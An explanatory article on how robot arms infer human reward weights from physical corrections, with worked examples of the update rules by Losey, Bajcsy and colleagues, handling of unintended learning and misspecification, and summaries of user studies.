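# Learning what people want from physical corrections of robots rather than from rankings

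## Corrections, demonstrations and comparisons as evidence of what people want

In learning from physical corrections, a robot uses the pushes, pulls and twists that people apply to it to estimate how they want a task done. The running example in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) is a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. The arm carries the mug high enough above the table that the mug would break if it slipped, so the person pushes the arm down. This push is a physical correction, and the robot's designer has to decide what the arm should do when the person lets go.

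### How a compliant arm responds

The mug goes back up if the arm uses impedance control, the most common controller on arms that people touch. Hogan (1985) proposed it in *Impedance Control* as a general way to manage contact between a robot and its surroundings. It makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to a moving point. The point marks where the arm should be at each moment on its planned trajectory, the path it would follow if nobody touched it. The spring pulls harder the farther the arm is from the point. The damper resists any difference in speed between the two, so the arm settles instead of bouncing. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) likens the connection to a rubber band.

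Suppose the spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre in the vertical direction. A steady downward push of 20 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water, then holds the mug 10 centimetres below its planned height. When the push stops, the spring lifts the mug back to that height. A softer spring would let the person move the arm farther with the same force, but it would still bring the mug back.

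Hogan had in mind tasks such as drilling, grinding and bending, where the material pushes back on the tool. His strategy was to control the arm's motion and also give it a "disturbance response" for deviations from that motion. "Disturbance" is an apt word for drilling, because the force from the metal holds no information about where the hole should go. Losey and colleagues list other responses that engineers have since built for contact with people: the arm can stop, go slack, move the way the person pushes, or re-time its path. With all of these, the arm resumes its old plan once the contact ends, so a person who wants the arm to hold a mug low has to keep pushing until the task is over.

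### The push as information

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed that robots treat a person's push as information about the goal. A robot plans the trajectory that is best according to the objective its designers gave it. A person who makes the effort to intervene evidently does not find that trajectory the best, so the objective was not quite right, and the push is evidence about the right one. If someone pushes down the arm of a robot carrying a mug, the robot should revise its objective, plan again and carry the mug low for the rest of the trip.

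Losey and colleagues use probability to explain the difference between treating a push as a disturbance and treating it as a correction. Treating it as a disturbance means assuming that any given push is equally probable whatever the person wants, so the robot has no reason to change its estimate of what they want. If the push is treated as a correction, the assumption is that people tend to push in ways that lead to results they like. A downward push is then more probable from someone who wants the mug low than from someone who does not care, so the robot can use the push to infer what the person wants.

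A robot that learns from physical corrections still uses impedance control. Its arm yields like a spring when pushed, which keeps the person safe, but the robot also changes the path to which the arm returns.

Learning from physical corrections depends on people pushing the robot on purpose. Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten participants, who used less force and spent less time in contact with the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it ran impedance control alone. But the experimenters had shown participants the path they wanted and asked them to get the robot to follow it, so the pushes were deliberate. The study is good evidence that a robot can use deliberate pushes, but it doesn't show how many pushes in an ordinary kitchen are deliberate.

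### Trajectories, features, weights and limits

To revise an objective, the robot needs one written in a form it can adjust. A trajectory, usually written ξ, is the sequence of positions the robot moves through over time. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory. In a simulated coffee-carrying task, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used four that matter: the height of the gripper above the table, the horizontal distance to a laptop, the horizontal distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. A reward weight says how much a feature counts. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight:

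$$R(\xi) = \theta_1 \Phi_1(\xi) + \theta_2 \Phi_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here Φ₁ is the value of the first feature over the whole trajectory and θ₁ is its weight. A positive weight means more of the feature is better, and a negative weight means less is better. The robot plans the trajectory with the highest total.

Suppose the robot can carry the mug along two paths. The high path averages 0.5 metres above the table and is 1.0 metre long. The low path averages 0.2 metres above the table but is 1.2 metres long, because it bends around a fruit bowl. Path length has a weight of −1 per metre. If height has a weight of zero, the high path scores −1.0 and the low path −1.2, so the robot carries the mug high. If height has a weight of −10 per metre, the scores are −6.0 and −3.2, so the robot carries it low. The two paths score equally when the height weight is about −0.67 per metre. A robot that chose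 the high path must have had a weaker height weight than that, and a person who pushes its arm down onto the low path is telling it that the weight should be stronger.

A weight always describes a trade-off. At −10 for height and −1 for length, one extra centimetre of height counts against a path as much as ten extra centimetres of length, so any height is justified if it avoids a long enough detour. A limit, which the technical literature usually calls a constraint, allows no such trade-off: "Never carry the mug more than 0.3 metres above the table" rules out the high path however much shorter it is.

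A person's push is consistent with either a trade-off or a limit. Someone who pushes the mug from 0.5 metres down to 0.2 may prefer it lower, other things being equal, or may refuse to have it above some height. A robot that learns a weight on height and one that learns a height limit behave alike until there is a reason to raise the mug. If a box 0.4 metres tall blocks the direct route, the robot with the weight may lift the mug over it, while the robot with the limit goes around or stops. The designer therefore has to decide whether the robot should learn a trade-off or a limit, separately from deciding which kind of feedback to collect.

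### Three kinds of feedback

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) distinguishes the kinds of feedback by what the person does and what the robot records. Its example is a factory worker who teaches a robot arm to attach a chair leg.

For a demonstration, the worker guides the arm by hand through the whole task while its motors stay passive. People also give demonstrations by remote control, or by doing the task themselves. The robot records one complete trajectory and treats it as close to the best the person could show. Giving such a demonstration is hard because the person has to attend to everything at once. Merker and colleagues describe someone who teaches a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen and steers well clear of the hot stove, but does not consistently keep the blade away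 from people.

In a correction, the robot does the task on its own and the worker steps in only where it goes wrong, perhaps to turn the chair leg to the right angle. The robot records the stretch of trajectory it was following, paired with the worker's replacement, and assumes that the replacement is better. The worker left the rest of the trajectory alone, which may mean that they approved of it or merely put up with it.

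To give a comparison, the worker watches the robot perform the task two or more times and says which attempt was better, without touching the arm. A ranking is a set of such choices. Comparisons take the least physical effort from the worker, and they also support the weakest assumption about what the worker wants. As Mehta and Losey point out, the robot may conclude that the chosen trajectory is better than the rejected one, but not that it is better than any other, so both may be bad.

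Besides corrections, demonstrations and comparisons, Bajcsy's lecture *Sources of human feedback* lists spoken or written language, the use of an off switch and the state in which people have left a room. The lecture presents a single mathematical framework for all of these, so a robot can combine several kinds of feedback and an experimenter can compare them.

### From behaviour to a reward

That mathematics comes from inverse reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain given behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) contrasts this with behaviour cloning, which learns to copy the action the expert took in each situation. Cloning is simpler, but small errors can carry the robot into situations the expert never showed, where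 the copied rule is unreliable. A reward can carry over to new situations. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes the arm closer to one table, and a robot that has learned a weight on height will also stay closer to a second table without another push.

Behaviour alone, however, never determines a single reward. Any observed behaviour is optimal under many different rewards, a problem Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If every weight is zero, all trajectories are equally good, so the zero reward is consistent with whatever a person does. In the mug example, every height weight more negative than −0.67 explains the low path equally well. Ng and Russell proposed preferring a reward that separates the observed behaviour as far as possible from the alternatives.

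People are also imperfect. Much of the later work assumes that they choose better trajectories more often than worse ones, with a probability that grows exponentially with the reward. When there are exactly two trajectories to choose from, A and B, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and is one half when they are equal. In the mug example, a height weight of −10 makes the low path's reward 2.8 higher than the other path's, and the formula gives a 94 per cent chance that the person chooses it. With a height weight of zero, the low path's reward is 0.2 lower, and the chance is 45 per cent. Suppose a robot initially considers these two weights equally likely, then sees the person choose the low path. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the weight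 is −10 rises from 50 to 68 per cent. A second choice of the low path would raise it to 81 per cent.

The formula also assumes that people mostly make mistakes when two options are close. Doubling all the weights leaves the best trajectory unchanged but raises the 94 per cent to more than 99, so the overall size of the weights represents how dependable the person is. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) adopts the model as a standard assumption but notes that it can be limiting. Merker and colleagues point out one limitation, which is that the usual version assumes the person weighed every feature. They give each feature its own factor, which drops to zero when the person was not attending to that feature.

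Mehta and Losey apply the same formula to all three kinds of feedback. They treat a correction as a comparison the person has created, in which the new stretch of trajectory beats the old one, and a demonstration as a set of comparisons against slightly distorted copies of itself. Their reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, so nobody has to list the features in advance. They score the learned trajectory by regret, which is how far its reward falls below that of the best possible trajectory, with both rewards measured by what the person truly wants. If the person's height weight is −10 and the low path is the best available, a robot that still carries the mug high has a regret of 2.8.

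### Where learning from corrections came from

Learning from physical corrections builds mostly on two earlier methods. Maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced in 2006, learns from complete demonstrations. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods of this family as requiring the demonstration to score higher than every alternative by a fixed margin. Coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), only requires the user to improve on the system's best guess, even if the result isn't the best possible. Jain and colleagues applied this method to robot arms in 2015. A person improved the robot's trajectory, and the robot did better the next time it performed the task.

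Bajcsy and colleagues started instead from a model of a robot that acts without being able to observe the person's objective, and they simplified it until a computer could handle it while the arm was moving. Their rule for adjusting the weights closely resembles those of the two older methods. Unlike those methods, theirs changes the robot's behaviour during the task in which the person pushes it, and it infers the whole trajectory the person intended from the force at one moment.

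They also made the problem easier by giving the robot its features in advance. Each task in their experiment had two, the arm's velocity and the one that needed correcting, such as height above the table. A kitchen has many more possible features. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, observe that a person who drags an arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could be what the person meant.

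## From a push to new reward weights

Once a designer has given the robot its features, the robot still has to learn how much weight to give each one. Losey and colleagues assume that the person knows these weights and that the robot must estimate them from pushes while it does the task. At each time step when someone is pushing, the robot measures the force, works out the trajectory the person seems to want, adjusts its weights and plans again.

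### A hidden reward

At any moment, the reward the person has in mind is

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

Here φ lists the feature values at that moment, each between 0 and 1, θ lists their weights, and θ · φ is the weighted sum. The push, u_h, is expressed as the torque (turning force) it produces at each joint of the arm, and the positive number λ measures how much the person minds pushing. The effort term rules out a solution in which the robot does well only because the person drags it through the task.

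If the robot knew θ, it would face an ordinary planning problem. Because θ is hidden, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot learns about the hidden part of the situation only through observations. Observations usually come from a sensor and change nothing, but here they are the person's pushes, which also move the arm and take effort.

To use a push as evidence, the robot needs to know how probable that push would be under each possible set of weights. Losey and colleagues assume that

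$$P(u_h \mid \theta) \propto e^{Q}$$

where Q is the total reward that follows from the push and the robot's own action together, provided the robot behaves ideally from then on. This extends the Bradley-Terry formula from two options to every push the person could have made. A robot that solved the whole problem would keep a belief, which is a probability for every possible θ. It would revise the belief by Bayes' rule after each push, and it would choose actions with an eye to what it might still learn.

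No computer can do this while a person has a hand on the arm. An arm with seven joints has 14 positions and velocities to keep track of, and every feature adds an unknown weight. Losey and colleagues point to recent solvers that could not find an exact solution within a second even for a toy problem with four state variables. They therefore simplify the problem in three ways:

- The robot plans as if it will know the true weights at the next time step. This splits the problem into estimating the weights and acting on the estimate. The result is called a QMDP.
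- It keeps one best estimate of the weights, written θ̂, in place of a full belief.
- It reasons about whole trajectories in place of single actions. Finding Q means working out the best behaviour from every situation for every candidate θ, whereas the reward of a trajectory is just a weighted sum of the features along it.

### From a force to an intended trajectory

Reasoning about trajectories creates a new difficulty, because the robot feels a force at one instant and needs a whole trajectory to compare with its plan. It gets one by bending the planned trajectory in the direction of the push:

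$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

The planned trajectory is ξ_r and the intended trajectory is ξ_h. U_h has one entry for each point along the path, and all are zero except the one at the moment of the push. The number μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A sets how the bend spreads.

Losey and colleagues use a matrix A that ties each point to its neighbours and keeps both ends of the path in place. If A treated every point separately, only the pushed point would move, and the path would jump to it and straight back. Suppose the path has five points between start and goal, and a push lowers the second one by 12 centimetres. The first point then drops by 6 centimetres, and the third, fourth and fifth by 9, 6 and 3. In the 2017 version, Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix based on acceleration, which rounds off the corner at the pushed point.

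This step comes from Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. In their version, a push bends only a stretch of the path ahead of the arm, and the path rejoins the original after a fixed interval. They shaped the bend to keep the motor force continuous where the stretch begins and ends, so the person doesn't feel a jolt. People who tried it on a haptic device, a motorised handle that pushes back, used less force and moved better than with impedance control alone. The device followed the bent path, whereas the later method uses that path only as evidence about the weights.

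The bent path is also a guess at what the person wants. Someone who pushes the mug down near the cabinet may want it low all the way to the table, but the bent path dips at the point of the push and then rises back towards the plan. The guess still moves the weights in the right direction, because the bent path is lower than the plan overall. It understates how much lower the person wants the mug, but the person can correct this by pushing again.

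### The update rule

The robot now has two trajectories to compare. Losey and colleagues take the probability of the intended one to be approximately

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) \approx e^{R(\xi_h) - R(\xi_r) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

A trajectory is more likely to be the one the person intended the more it improves on the plan, and less likely the farther it is from the plan, because large changes take effort. The exact formula would involve every trajectory the person might have wanted. The approximation comes from considering only those close to the plan.

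The robot also needs a reason not to change its weights too much after one push. Losey and colleagues assume beforehand that the true weights probably lie near the current estimate, with a bell-shaped distribution whose variance is α. The new best estimate is then the θ that maximises

$$\theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha} \lVert \theta - \hat\theta \rVert^2$$

where Φ stands for the feature totals over a whole trajectory. The effort term has gone, since it does not depend on θ. On its own, the first part would keep growing as the weights grew, so it has no maximum. The second part pulls the weights back towards the old estimate. The slope of the whole expression is zero at

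$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha \big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

In this update rule, α is the learning rate. A feature's weight goes up if the feature is higher on the intended trajectory than on the planned one and down if it is lower, in proportion to the difference. Losey and colleagues call this version "all-at-once" because one push adjusts every weight.

Suppose a robot carrying a mug has a reward with two features, closeness to the table and uprightness of the mug. Their weights start at 0 and 0.5, so the mug's height does not affect the reward at first. The learning rate is 0.5. The person pushes the arm down, which also tips the mug slightly.

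| Feature | Planned trajectory | Intended trajectory | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to table | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Cup uprightness | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Under the old weights, the planned trajectory scores 0.45 and the intended one 0.40. Under the new weights, they score 0.445 and 0.48, so the robot now rates the intended trajectory higher. But if the arm can carry the mug just as low while keeping it as upright as before, that trajectory scores 0.525, and the planner will choose it instead. The drop in the uprightness weight is a side effect the person probably did not want.

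With a learning rate of 0.1, the same push would produce weights of 0.04 and 0.49, and the robot would still rate its old plan higher. It would take three such pushes to make the robot switch plans. A higher rate means the person has to push less, but it also lets an accidental knock change the task.

The robot applies the rule at every time step during a push, so a push that lasts twice as long moves the weights roughly twice as far. The derivation assumes that observations at different time steps are independent given the weights, but those from a single push clearly are not. Losey and colleagues mention later work that handles corrections that depend on each other.

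After each update the robot plans a new trajectory from the start of the task to the goal, even when the arm is already partway along. Planning from the arm's current position would take less computing time, but the plan would then always pass through wherever the person had just pushed the arm, so the impedance controller's spring would not pull the arm back. People use that pull to feel where the robot plans to go and whether they need to push again.

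### What the simplifications give up

A robot that keeps only one best estimate of the reward weights cannot tell a well-supported weight from a guess. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a coffee-carrying arm away from a laptop near a table. The push also moves the arm away from the table, so the robot learns to avoid both, although the person may be happy for it to cross the table. In their words, such a robot "falsely assumes that it completely understands" what the person wants.

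Their remedy is a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking something through noisy measurements, such as the position of an aircraft. It stores an uncertainty alongside each estimate. The update rule keeps its form, but a matrix replaces the single learning rate, so the robot can change an uncertain weight a lot and a well-established one only a little. They tested this in simulation, with 48 arrangements of start position, laptop and table. The simulated person corrected only the worst point on each path, which violated the filter's assumptions about human error. Even so, the robot's weights and behaviour improved faster than with the ordinary rule.

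A robot can also use its uncertainty about the weights to decide how to act. When nobody is there to correct it, it can plan for the worst of the plausible weights and stay away from the table until it has learned more. While it is still learning, it can choose a starting position that makes corrections informative. If the planned path is far from the laptop, for example, no small push changes the laptop feature, so the robot learns nothing about that feature's weight.

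Choosing where to start partly restores the information gathering that the QMDP assumption removes. Under that assumption, the robot expects to know the weights at the next time step, so it will never slow down near the laptop to see whether the person reacts. A benefit of the assumption is that the robot never counts on the person's help. It plans its path as if it were alone and treats a push purely as information.

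When the robot reasons about trajectories, it mainly loses information about timing. Bending a path can speed up or slow down part of the motion, but the whole task still takes the same time, so someone who wants it done more slowly can't bring this about with a push. Losey and colleagues accept that learning such preferences would require another way of inferring the intended trajectory, or a return to reasoning about single actions. The trajectory version also drops the original model's allowance for a person who gives a small nudge and expects the robot to work out the rest, because it takes the bent path as what the person wanted.

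### Simulations of the method

To measure some of these losses, Losey and colleagues simulated a robot carrying coffee to a table as a point moving in a plane. This problem is small enough for a computer to solve the QMDP with its full belief. The robot's initial reward depends only on the length of its path, so it heads straight for the goal, but the simulated person wants the coffee closer to table height.

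When this person behaved exactly as the model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the fuller solution and 0.62 for the fast method, about 13 per cent higher. In another run, the person guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. The fuller solution again learned faster, and it had the lowest regret because the person corrected it at one fewer time step. Plain impedance control did much worse than either learner, and Losey and colleagues call the gap between the two learners negligible by comparison.

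That is fair for this problem, but the problem was very easy. Only one weight was unknown, and the fuller solution considered just two values for it, 0 and 1. With so few possibilities, a single estimate loses little of the information a belief would keep. The fuller solution also relies on the QMDP assumption, so the comparison cannot measure what a robot loses by never acting to gather information.

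Another simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn weights at all. A robot that merely bends its path also changes its plan when someone pushes it, and it needs no features. The simulated person wanted the coffee kept away from a laptop, and both robots bent their paths in the same way. One then followed the bent path, while the other used it to update a weight on the laptop feature and planned again. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The bending robot's path shifted a little with each push, and the person had to make more corrections and spend more effort. (One sentence in the article has the effort the other way round, but its conclusion and the caption to the results agree that learning took less.)

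The learning robot had an advantage in this test because the laptop was one of its two features. If the person had been steering the arm around something the robot had no feature for, the robot would have had no suitable weight to change, and the bent path would have been the better response.

### The first user study

The first test of the method with people was the ten-person study by Bajcsy and colleagues, which Losey and colleagues report again in their longer article. The participants came from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds and none with experience of this robot, a seven-joint JACO2 arm made by the company Kinova. After a practice task, they corrected the arm in three household tasks:

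- The arm carried a cup without regard to its tilt, and participants had to get it to keep the cup upright.
- It carried a cup too high, and they had to bring it closer to the table.
- It carried a cup over a laptop, and they had to make it go around.

Every participant did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with plain impedance control, and the experimenters varied which came first. The impedance robot ran the same program without the weight update, so learning was the only difference.

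Participants taught the robot objectives that the experimenters had shown them, rather than their own preferences, and were told to intervene as little as possible. Setting the objectives let the experimenters score the result, which they could not have done with preferences known only to the participants. The study therefore tested whether people can convey a known goal by pushing the robot, whereas people at home may have only a vague idea of what they want or change their minds halfway.

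When the robot learned from corrections, people used significantly less force and spent significantly less time in contact with it in each of the three tasks, and its trajectories came significantly closer to the desired ones. A second attempt at a task improved results slightly with impedance control and not at all with learning, which may mean that impedance control is easier to get used to.

Participants also rated both robots on seven-point scales, where a higher number is better:

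| Rating | Impedance control | Learning | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | Yes |
| It took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | Yes |
| It worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | Yes |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | No |
| Its response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | No |

The experimenters expected the learning robot to seem more predictable, but it did not. Ten people are too few to show that the two robots were equally predictable, but the comments suggest a real difficulty. One participant found that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. The update rule can produce this effect. The weights change a little with every push, but the best trajectory may stay the same until they pass a threshold and then change all at once, as it does on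 the third push in the example with a learning rate of 0.1. The person feels the arm resist repeatedly and then suddenly give way, and can't tell beforehand how close the change is.

The large gains in the other ratings are partly due to a weak baseline. With impedance control, participants had to hold the cup down for much of a 15-second trajectory, so almost any robot that remembered the push would have done better. A robot that only bends its path would have been a stronger baseline, but the study did not include one. The evidence that learning weights is better than bending the path therefore comes from the simulation.

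The robot also had little to work out, because in each task it could change only the weight that needed changing. It had to learn, for example, how much the table mattered, but not whether the person meant the table, the cup or the laptop. The experimenters scored each trajectory only on the feature to be corrected, so a participant who tipped the cup while pushing it towards the table would have scored no worse.

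### What later work keeps and changes

Researchers still start from this method, but they keep different parts of it. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) keeps the premise that the corrected trajectory is better than the one it replaced, which it describes as a common assumption in earlier work. It replaces the weighted sum of known features with a more flexible scoring function, trained on pairs of trajectories using 876 corrections from 120 people, compared with ten participants in the 2017 work. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) also describes corrections as evidence about the parameters of a reward, and adds information about when the person steps in. Ngui and colleagues let people correct the scene instead of the robot's motion, for example by moving the laptop out of the way.

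Other systems bend the path. *MOMO* (2026) describes a system that tracks how much energy a person puts into each direction of the arm's motion and converts it into an index of intention between 0 and 1. When the index exceeds a set level, the system adds a point that the path must pass through, leaving distant parts of the path unchanged. In *Learning a Shape-adaptive Assist-as-needed Rehabilitation Policy from Therapist-informed Input* (2025), a therapist feels a robot replay a patient's movement and pushes where it should be different. The system bends that part of the reference path for the next round of therapy. It deliberately does not update weights, because new weights would change the whole path, including the parts that already suit the patient.

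Whether a robot should only bend its path or also learn a new reward weight depends on why the person pushed. If the reason applies elsewhere, as with a laptop that may be in a different place tomorrow, a robot that only bends its path will need the same push again. If the reason applies to just one spot, a new weight changes the robot's behaviour in places where nobody objected to it. The force alone is not enough to determine which kind of reason the person had.

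*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the closest descendant of the 2017 method and combines pushes with spoken comments. It uses the same probability model and update rule, and its baseline is that rule without speech. In its user study, 15 people corrected a simulated car through a steering wheel and gave ratings on the scales from the first user study. They found QuickLAP significantly more understandable and collaborative than the baseline, but again not significantly more predictable.

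In a simulated arm task where the shortest route to the goal ran through an obstacle, the error in the learned weights was 0.1018 with pushes alone and 0.0444 with QuickLAP. Pushing the arm clear of the obstacle also pushed it away from the goal. The push-only rule adjusted the weights for both the obstacle and the goal, although the simulated person only wanted to avoid the obstacle.

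## When a push changes more than the person meant

When the person pushed the mug down and tipped it slightly, the robot's weight on uprightness fell from 0.5 to 0.45, although the person had no complaint about how upright the mug was. The robot applies the update rule at every time step of a push, so ten steps in a row with the same differences would reduce the weight to zero, and the robot would carry the mug at any angle. The person would then have to push again to restore a weight that was right at the start. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

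### Updating one feature at a time

Their remedy is to assume that the person means to change only one feature at any moment, which leaves the robot to work out which one. In principle it could calculate, for each feature in turn, how its planned trajectory would change if that feature's weight changed a little. It would then pick the feature whose predicted change best matched the effect of the push. These calculations take too long while someone is pushing, so Losey and colleagues assume that a change in a weight mainly affects the feature it belongs to. The robot then only has to find the feature that changed most,

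$$i^* = \arg\max_i \big|\Phi_i(\xi_h) - \Phi_i(\xi_r)\big|$$

and update that feature's weight alone:

$$\hat\theta_{i^*,\,\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{i^*} + \alpha \big(\Phi_{i^*}(\xi_h) - \Phi_{i^*}(\xi_r)\big)$$

In the mug example, closeness to the table changed by 0.4 and uprightness by 0.1. The robot therefore raises the closeness weight from 0 to 0.20, as before, and leaves the uprightness weight at 0.5. The intended trajectory now scores 0.52 and the old plan 0.49, so the robot still lowers the mug.

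The comparison makes sense only if the features share a scale. If the robot measured height in millimetres and tilt in radians, the height figure would nearly always be larger, so Losey and colleagues scale the features to be equally sensitive. The robot also chooses again at every time step, so a person can lower the mug first and straighten it afterwards.

The shortcut can fail when changing one feature also changes another. A low path that bends around a fruit bowl is both lower and longer. If a push lengthened the path more than it lowered it, the robot would change the weight on length. The slower calculation would predict some extra length from a height correction, so it could still identify height as what the person meant to change.

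Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in a simulation. The robot's features were path length, closeness to the table and distance from the person, and only its weight for closeness to the table was wrong. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both rules produced the same behaviour. Another simulated person pushed with random errors and tended to pull the arm towards their own body. This person had to correct the all-at-once robot in an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot in 3.56. The all-at-once robot had learned early in the task that distance from the person mattered, and the person had to undo that.

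### Twelve people try both rules

The user study had twelve participants, eleven with technical backgrounds, and used the same arm as the earlier study. The robot had features for path length, distance from the table and the angle of the cup. In one task it carried the cup too high. In the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle, so participants had two weights to correct. They knew which rule the robot was using and how it worked, but nobody told them to correct one thing at a time.

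| What the experimenters measured | Only the table weight wrong | Table and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Cup angle on the final plan | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
| Table distance on the final plan | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-at-a-time | Fewer with one-at-a-time |

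Participants also felt that the one-at-a-time robot was better at changing what they wanted it to change, and that they had less to undo. But the benefit was mostly in what the robot had learned by the end. Participants pushed for about as long and as hard with either rule, and the choice of rule had no significant overall effect on the regret of the trajectory the arm followed.

The worse table distance in the easier task is surprising because the one-at-a-time rule clearly did better in the simulation, where a single weight was also wrong. Losey and colleagues do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that the rule discards evidence. Whenever a participant's push tilted the cup more than it lowered it, the robot learned only about the cup during that time step, while the all-at-once robot adjusted the table weight at every step. Another possible reason is that the simulated person's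 errors were easier to filter out than real ones. Losey and colleagues suspect that the one-at-a-time rule helps more as the teaching gets more complicated, which is plausible, but the study tested at most two wrong weights.

### When the robot has no feature for what the person wants

Neither rule helps if the person cares about something the robot cannot represent. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which a person pushes the robot's arm away from her body. The robot has a feature for distance from the table but none for distance from people, and the push also happens to lower the arm slightly. The robot infers that she wants the arm closer to the table. The one-at-a-time rule would make the same mistake, since the table feature changed more than any of the robot's other features.

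A robot's hypothesis space is the set of rewards it can consider. When what the person wants lies outside this space, roboticists call the problem misspecification. Even a robot that tracks its own uncertainty fails in this case, because it works out which reward in the space is most probable but does not account for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

Bobu and colleagues found a clue in the effort people make. Someone who wanted the arm lower would push it down. A push that goes mostly sideways and lowers the arm only slightly is a wasteful way to lower it, so the person probably wanted something else. Their model of how people push has an extra number, β:

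$$P(u_h \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{\beta \left(R(\xi_h) - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2\right)}$$

The robot treats every push as a disturbance when β is zero, and assumes the person almost always makes the best possible push when β is very large. Earlier methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it from each push and use it as a measure of confidence. A low value suggests that none of the available rewards explains the push.

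Ideally the robot would estimate β and the weights together, but this takes too long to do during a push. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the faster, three-step version.

**Measure the wasted effort.** The robot searches for the gentlest push, u*, that would have changed its features by the same amount as the real one. The difference in squared effort between the two is the waste, d. Given d, the probability of the real push is proportional to

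$$\beta^{k/2} e^{-\beta \lambda d}$$

where k is the number of joint torques that make up a push. The first factor favours a high β and the second penalises it for waste. The product peaks at

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2 \lambda d}, \qquad d = \lVert u_h \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that effort is squared force and that the robot's one feature is height, which only the downward part of a push affects. A push of 10 newtons down and 1 newton sideways wastes 1 unit of effort. A push of 5 newtons down and 10 newtons sideways wastes 100 units, so the confidence assigned to it is a hundred times lower.

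The absolute size of the confidence estimate β̂ means little, so the robot needs examples to turn it into a probability. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup, with one push each time. They then calculated β̂ as if the robot could represent various subsets of these features. β̂ was significantly higher when the subset included the feature that the person was correcting. Using the values with and without that feature, the robot can apply Bayes' rule to find the probability p that a new push concerns something it can represent.

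**Scale the update.** The robot multiplies the usual change in the weights by a share c:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta + \alpha\, c\, \big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

$$c = \frac{p\, e^{\hat\theta_{\text{new}} \cdot \Delta\Phi}}{p\, e^{\hat\theta_{\text{new}} \cdot \Delta\Phi} + (1-p)\, N(\Delta\Phi)}$$

ΔΦ is the change in the features, and N is a bell curve centred on no change, which describes the feature changes the robot expects from a push about something else. When p is 1, c is also 1 and the robot follows the ordinary rule, but it learns nothing when p is 0. With c at 0.1, the push on the mug would raise the closeness weight by 0.02 instead of 0.20. The robot solves for the new weights numerically because they appear on both sides of the equation.

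In practice Bobu and colleagues calculate β̂ separately for each feature, because people often disturb several at once.

### Does learning less help?

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on another twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds. The robot carried the cup too high in two tasks and at the wrong angle in the other two. In one task of each pair, the robot had no feature for what participants had to correct. Each participant worked with a robot that estimated β and with one that kept β fixed and so learned from every push in full.

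When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly reduced regret (p = 0.001), measured as the gap between the features of the ideal and executed trajectories. The weights also changed significantly less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the two methods. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small disadvantage from estimating β, but the regret results were so similar (p = 0.9991) that a large one is unlikely. Participants noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but they did not find that it understood them better or did the task better overall.

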